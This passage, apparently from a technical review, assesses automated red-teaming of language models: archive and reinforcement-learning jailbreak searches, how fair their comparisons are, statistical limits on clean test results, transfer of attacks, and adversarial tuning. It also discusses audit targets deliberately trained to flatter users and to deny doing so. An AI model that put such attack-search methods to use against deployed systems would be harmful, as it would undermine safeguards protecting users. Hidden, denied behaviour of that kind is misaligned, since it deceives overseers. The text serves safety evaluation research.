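Rainbow's count was exactly 100 on all four targets, while RainbowPlus's ranged from 6,370 to 10,418. Rainbow's limit of one attack per cell almost certainly explains its count. The study lists ten risk categories, and ten attack styles would make a grid of 100 cells. Wang and colleagues describe their 11 styles as Rainbow's with one addition, which also suggests that Rainbow had ten. A grid of that size would limit Rainbow to 100 attacks, however long it ran and however many good ones it found.

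RainbowPlus had a much higher limit, and could have stored up to 20,000 attacks, because it ran for 1,000 rounds with 20 mutations in each. The ratio of 104 to 1 therefore reflects the difference in storage rules and is very weak evidence of how many different weaknesses the searches found.

The diversity scores don't show how varied RainbowPlus's full set of 10,418 attacks is. Dang and colleagues measured Self-BLEU on single words, and both methods scored about 0.84 on Ministral, where 1 would mean no overlap. But because Self-BLEU takes so long to calculate on large sets, they measured it for a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best attack in each cell. The full set has about 104 attacks per cell, and many could be small variations on one another.

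The version of RainbowPlus with one attack per cell gives a fairer comparison. Its success rate on Ministral, averaged over six sets of starting prompts, was 96%, against 59% for Rainbow. If both had filled all 100 cells, they would have found about 96 and 59 working attacks. On Gemma 2 9B, the average success rates were 86% and 6%. RainbowPlus still has a large advantage on Gemma, but it is closer to 14 to 1 than to the 72 to 1 calculated from the counts of stored attacks.

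Some of this advantage may come from extra tries. RainbowPlus could choose the best of many candidates for each cell, and it stored only attacks that a small version of Llama Guard 3 rated at least 60% likely to have worked. A larger version of the same classifier scored the test, which is better than using one classifier for both steps, though the two versions may share mistakes. The Rainbow baseline was also a reimplementation, because the original code isn't public. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that differences from the original could have affected the baseline's results.

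The RainbowPlus paper compared its method with nine other attacks on the 400 requests in HarmBench. RainbowPlus had an average attack success rate of 81.1%, slightly above the 77.2% of AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of the other attacks. RainbowPlus generated ten candidates per request, and a request counted as a success if any of them worked. The other attacks' scores on open models came from earlier papers, so the budgets may well have differed. On GPT-4.1 Nano, where the RainbowPlus team ran AutoDAN-Turbo themselves, RainbowPlus scored 6.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 20.5%.

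None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of the grid. The success-maximising counterpart to an archive search is the same search without categories. It would use the same mutating model, starting attacks and number of candidates, but keep the highest-scoring attacks in a single list. Researchers would sort both sets of attacks into kinds only after the searches had finished. If the single list contained as many kinds as the archive, the grid would not have increased the variety of attacks.

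Newer evolutionary searches could use the same control. Wang and colleagues mention two from 2026. EvoJail balances success against variety of terms, and a search by Sun and Karafili uses genetic algorithms and evolution strategies. The control for EvoJail would switch off the reward for varied terms and leave the rest unchanged.

### How fair the four comparisons were

| Study | Success-maximising baseline | Equal budget | Separate judge for success | Matched success |
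|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, flow network with retraining | REINFORCE with a KL penalty | No. REINFORCE trained for longer but had no retraining phase. | No | No |
| Kwon and colleagues, S-GFN | PPO with an entropy bonus | Equal numbers of test attacks; training queries not compared | Not in the main test | Yes, at 92% to 94% |
| Wang and colleagues, QDRT | REINFORCE with a KL penalty | Yes, for evaluations and training steps | No, though a separate model relabelled the styles | No |
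| Dang and colleagues, RainbowPlus | None trained on success alone | Unclear. RainbowPlus tested up to 20 candidates per round. | Partly, with a larger model from the same family | No |

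## What greater diversity shows about coverage and defence

Even a fair comparison shows only that one attacker's successful attacks are more varied than another's. It doesn't show that the attacker has found more of the target's weaknesses, or that training on its attacks would make the target safer.

Many tactics can exploit a single weakness. If the web-page assistant treated any text on a page as if its user had written it, editor's notes, fake footnotes and false captions would all work, and one repair would stop them all. The same tactic can also exploit different weaknesses. An editor's note might work in English because the assistant defers to editors, and in Welsh because the assistant's safety training included very little Welsh.

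Measures of text variety can't show whether attacks exploit different weaknesses. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks with a high average embedding distance were often concentrated in a few categories of harm, so it also measures variety across harm categories. This second measure shows whether attacks differ in subject, but attacks on different subjects may still exploit the same weakness.

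### Planting failures and looking for them

The most direct test of coverage is to plant known weaknesses in a target and count how many each attacker finds. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users or favouring a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigating agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

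With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three extra tools, each of which had another model write a varied batch of prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The same prompting techniques without the batches gave about 35%, so the gain came from the batches. However, the batches also sent extra prompts to the target, so the gain could be due to the variety of the prompts or their number. A control with equally large batches of similar prompts would separate the two effects.

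The benefit also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It was largest in models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and largely disappeared in models that had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group is more like models with natural weaknesses.

An attacker with a lower overall success rate can still find failures that others miss. Giving the agent conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, lowered its overall success to 30.9%, but it identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri. Its score for a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. A comparison should therefore list which failures each attacker found as well as how many.

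Researchers also need to check that the planted failures are present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% interval for its lead over an ordinary model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, so if an attacker found nothing in the other six, there may have been little to find.

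If planting failures is impractical, researchers can hold back failures that users or human red-teamers have already reported and count how many each attacker rediscovers. This test favours attackers that work the same way as the people who found those failures.

### Repairing one attack and retrying the others

Another test checks whether different attacks share a cause:

1. Sort the successful attacks into kinds.
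2. Train a copy of the target to resist one kind, with harmless requests mixed in.
3. Try new attacks of every kind on the repaired copy.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each kind.

If repairing the target against fake editor's notes also stops fake footnotes, and vice versa, the two attacks probably exploit the same weakness. However, related attacks will look independent if the repair only teaches the target to recognise certain wording, which testing new attacks of the repaired kind can reveal. A repair that makes the target refuse too much will make unrelated attacks look related, and testing harmless requests can reveal this.

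Kwon and colleagues ran a version of this test on whole attack methods. They trained copies of their target to refuse the attacks from one method, then attacked each copy with the others:

| Attacks used in the test | Success before tuning | After tuning on flow-network attacks | After tuning on S-GFN attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, the success-maximising attacker | 91.7% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Ordinary flow network | 93.8% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
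| S-GFN | 92.6% | 22.5% | 0.75% |

Tuning on S-GFN's attacks stopped nearly all the flow network's attacks, but tuning on the flow network's attacks left many of S-GFN's working. This is better evidence of wider coverage than S-GFN's larger number of clusters, because it shows that a defence based on the other method's attacks fails to stop some of S-GFN's.

The comparison with PPO is less complete. The researchers didn't tune a copy of the model on PPO's attacks, so we don't know how many S-GFN attacks would still have worked against it. They also trained every copy on public collections of harmful requests, which may have been enough to stop PPO's few attacks.

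### Estimating what an attacker has yet to find

Neither test shows how much remains undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate, mentioned earlier, gives a partial answer. Alan Turing and Irving Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014), and *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing. It is simple to calculate:

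chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of successes and f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once among them.

Suppose a trained attacker produces 400 successes against the web-page assistant, and people sort them into 23 kinds, 12 of which appeared only once. The chance that the next success is of a new kind is about 12/400, or 3%, so the attacker would need about 33 more successes to find one. That is about 167 tries if a fifth of them succeed.

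The estimate works because rare kinds that appeared once indicate how many similar kinds didn't appear at all. If kind k makes up a share p_k of successes, then

expected f₁ / n = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^(n − 1),

while the expected chance of a new kind is

Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n.

These are nearly equal when n is large. The first is slightly higher, so the estimate is a little conservative on average.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the estimate to developers deciding whether to release software. They describe it as a conservative upper bound, but a single estimate can easily be too low. In one simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples.

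The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds are missing. In the example, the 3% could be 30 undiscovered kinds that each make up 0.1% of successes, or 3,000 kinds that each make up 0.001%.

The main assumption is that every success is an independent draw from the same distribution. An attacker that is still learning breaks this assumption, because its later attacks depend on its earlier ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied a similar problem in programs that search for software bugs by generating inputs and building on promising ones. Standard estimates substantially understated the remaining risk, because the chance of finding a particular bug rose as the program learned. Reaching an engineer's intended level of safety might have taken a search orders of magnitude longer than those estimates suggested.

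Researchers can avoid this by stopping training, drawing new attacks from the fixed attacker, and applying the formula to those. They must also count the attacks before removing duplicates. Otherwise, an archive that keeps one attack per cell would make every kind seem to have appeared only once, and the estimate would be 100%.

Even with fixed sampling, the result depends on the attacker as much as on the target. If an attacker has come to write only editor's notes, f₁ is zero and so is the estimated chance of a new kind. That attacker is unlikely to find anything new, but another might quickly find many new weaknesses.

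### What a run of failed attacks can prove

The Good–Turing formula needs some successes. If every attack fails, a different calculation limits how high p, the success rate per try, could be. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent tries all fail, to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this bound to tests of language models. If a target resists all 520 prompts in a test the size of AdvBench, its failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a persistent adversary who made 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

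Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours a low failure rate over a higher one. Suppose the rate is either p or half of p. The probability of a clean result at the higher rate, divided by its probability at the lower rate, is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

A ratio of 0.1 means that a clean result is ten times as likely at the lower rate. The number of prompts needed to reach a given standard rises steeply as failures become rarer:

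| Standard of evidence | If p is 1% | If p is 0.1% | If p is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean result is twice as likely at the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A target that fails at rate p has less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| A clean result is ten times as likely at the lower rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

Kaur then compared eight published test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts, against these standards. Seven were large enough for the 5% standard at a failure rate of 1%, but none was large enough at 0.1%. They were worse at comparing two models. If one model failed 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, the suites would have had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it reliably would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

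These results depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed failure rates, so they don't measure the quality of the suites. One suite tests whether models wrongly refuse safe requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur also looked at nine public documents from AI developers. Only one reported result included the exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests, and no document reported how strongly its results depended on each other.

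One of Kaur's conclusions needs careful reading because the strength of the evidence depends on the failure rate being considered. With 520 prompts and a possible failure rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the lower rate over 1%, because a 1% rate would usually produce about five failures. A developer should still fix the one failure. When the possible rate is 0.01%, a single failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result, and it favours the 0.01% rate over the lower one.

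### Where more attacks do not help

More prompts add little if they are variations on a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

effective number of tries = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 149 independent ones. Expanding the set to 10,000 prompts raises that only to about 196, and no number of extra variations can take it above 200. AdvBench itself contains 24 prompts on almost exactly the same topic, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

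Variety therefore has a real statistical benefit, since a set with more independent templates provides more evidence. Several other problems remain however varied or numerous the attacks are:

- *The wrong population.* A clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on failures in another. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to ordinary user requests. They may still resemble real attacks, which Kaur didn't have data to test.
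- *Dependent tries.* If an attacker uses each reply to plan its next message, a hundred messages make up one campaign. To get a second independent trial, researchers have to start again with no shared information.
- *Extremely rare failures.* With 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't even double the odds in favour of the lower rate if p is below about 0.0014%.

The last limit applies when the failure rate is fixed, but a better attacker can make a hidden failure appear more often, which is much more efficient than sending more prompts. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of models with a weakness and 10% of models without it. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a possible failure rate of 0.1%.

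A campaign that succeeds against 90% of models with a weakness and 90% of models without it would provide no evidence that a particular model has the weakness. Researchers therefore need to test an attacker on models known to have the weakness and on models known not to have it. Models with the planted failures described above could serve as the first group.

### Do varied attacks work on other models?

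Lee and colleagues tested whether attacks developed against one model also worked on others. They trained attackers against Gemma 2B, drew 1,024 attacks from each, and tried them on ten other models.

REINFORCE produced nearly identical attacks that almost always worked on Gemma 2B. When tried on ten other models, they succeeded 91% of the time on Mistral 7B and never worked on the other nine. Attacks from the flow network with retraining succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on those ten models. In a separate test, 65% of the attacks that a retrained attacker developed against Llama 2 7B also worked on GPT-4o.

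The retrained attacker's advantage is large, but the baseline had in effect only one attack to transfer. The researchers report averages over five runs, and REINFORCE's results on Mistral varied by less than a percentage point. Five separately trained attackers would probably have settled on different attacks and varied more, so the five runs may have been samples from one attacker. Pooling several REINFORCE attackers would have better tested how often success-maximising attacks transfer.

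Transfer also doesn't prove that an attacker found many weaknesses. A single weakness common to all ten models could explain it.

### Are varied attacks better training data?

Lee and colleagues also tested the training-data claim directly. They tuned copies of Gemma 2B to refuse 1,024 attacks from each method, then tried new attacks on every copy. The table shows how often three kinds of attack worked. The second column is calculated from each method's success rate before tuning.

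| Attacks used for tuning | Number that had worked on Gemma | Few-shot attacks | Flow network alone | Flow network with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | | 18.3% | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| Few-shot | About 190 | 15.2% | 10.8% | 82.5% |
| REINFORCE | About 1,010, nearly identical | 17.2% | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| Flow network alone | About 120 | 17.7% | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| Flow network with retraining | About 870 | 1.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

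Only the retrained attacker's attacks produced a strong defence. The defence's benefit against the few-shot attacks is the most informative result, because a different attacker generated those attacks. But both attackers used the same public collections of harmful requests, so their attacks may have been similar.

The paper also reports that every tuned copy, including this one, resisted attacks from REINFORCE and from the novelty-reward attacker. Of the two, only REINFORCE's attack had worked before tuning.

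The table leaves out the copy tuned on novelty-reward attacks because its published results look unreliable. Both flow-network attackers' success rates against it match their rates against the untuned model to two decimal places, as does the spread between runs.

The training sets differed in their number of successful attacks as well as in variety. The retrained attacker supplied about seven times as many successes as the flow network alone, and tuning on attacks that a model already refuses may teach it very little. REINFORCE supplied even more successes, but a thousand copies of one attack teach a model little more than one copy would. The experiment gives good evidence that a varied set of working attacks is better than one repeated attack. It doesn't show that a diversity-seeking method is better than a success-maximising one once duplicates are removed and attacks from earlier checkpoints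 are included.

The strongest defence barely changed the model's scores on six standard benchmarks of general ability, but none of those benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. Some of the defence's protection could have come from making the model refuse too much.

A fairer experiment would equalise these things:

- *The attacks.* Each training set should contain the same number of attacks after removing near-duplicates, with the same share of successes and the same mix of goals.
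- *The tuning.* Each copy should receive the same number of training steps, the same style of refusals and the same harmless examples, with several seeds.
- *Refusals of harmless requests.* Researchers should compare copies that refuse equally few of them.

A second version could test which method is more useful in practice by giving both attackers the same query budget and training on whatever attacks they find. The matched version would test whether variety itself helps.

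### Later evidence on defence

*Active Attacks* repeated the experiment on four newer models. The trained attackers had equal numbers of queries during training, and each method supplied 1,024 attacks for tuning. It also used attacks developed against the smallest target, Qwen2.5 1.5B, to tune nine larger models. The table gives the average share of attacks that the tuned models resisted. The last column is calculated from the results for individual models.

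| Source of the tuning attacks | Four original targets | Nine larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating public harmful requests | 55.8% | 75.6% |
| REINFORCE | 81.5% | 72.7% |
| Novelty reward | 82.9% | 74.4% |
| Flow network with retraining | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| Active Attacks | 99.7% | 98.6% |

On the original targets, the flow network's lead over REINFORCE is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The novelty reward's lead is too small to distinguish from chance. The flow network led REINFORCE on six of the larger models and trailed on three. Most of its average lead came from Llama 3.1 8B, and without that model the average lead would have been less than a percentage point.

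The new method does much better than all of these. It repeatedly tunes the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then replaces the attacker with a fresh copy and clears its memory. The final training set combines attacks from every round. However, the test includes attacks from the same methods that supplied the training data, which gives each defence an advantage against the kind of attack it was trained on.

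The same process also strengthened REINFORCE, which has no reward for variety. A developer may therefore be able to improve coverage by repairing the target and starting a new success-maximising attacker. Tava's co-trained attacker narrowed even though its target kept learning, possibly because Tava never restarted the attacker.

Other studies test the claim less directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that tuning Llama 2 7B on Rainbow Teaming attacks also protected it against other attacks, with a 0.5% loss of helpfulness. This shows that these attacks were useful, but not that they were more useful than a success-maximising attacker's. *TRIDENT* (2025) compared its varied training set with six others and attributes its better results to variety, though datasets from different sources also differ in other ways.

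The choice of test can exaggerate all these benefits. *AutoRed* (2025) reports a large improvement on prompts similar in style to its training data, and attributes the gain to that similarity. A defence needs to be tested on attacks that differ from its training data in both source and style.

### When one reliable attack matters more

For a worst-case estimate, a single reliable attack can matter more than many weak ones. An attack that works 90% of the time is more dangerous than twenty independent attacks that each work 5% of the time, since the chance that at least one of the twenty works is only 64%. A developer who averages over the varied set would see a 5% success rate and could badly underestimate the danger.

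*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports that 30 published attacks had an average success rate of only 9% against GPT-OSS-120B. Half of the attacks never worked, but one succeeded 82% of the time, so an adversary who knew about it would have no reason to use the others.

But nobody could have known which attack was the worst without trying different ones. A success-maximising attacker that settled early on a weaker attack might never have found it. Variety can therefore help find the worst attack, even if the final estimate depends on that attack alone.

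Finding new attack routes and confirming weaknesses may call for different attackers. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested AI agents on a deliberately vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs. The paper recommends the more reliable model for confirming weaknesses and the more varied one for finding new routes.

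A reliable attack may also be easy to stop once the developer knows about it. In the experiment by Kwon and colleagues, PPO's success rate fell from 92% to almost zero after any of the repairs. The worst remaining attack then matters, so researchers should attack the repaired target again. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) does this by tuning the target on each round's attacks before starting the next round.
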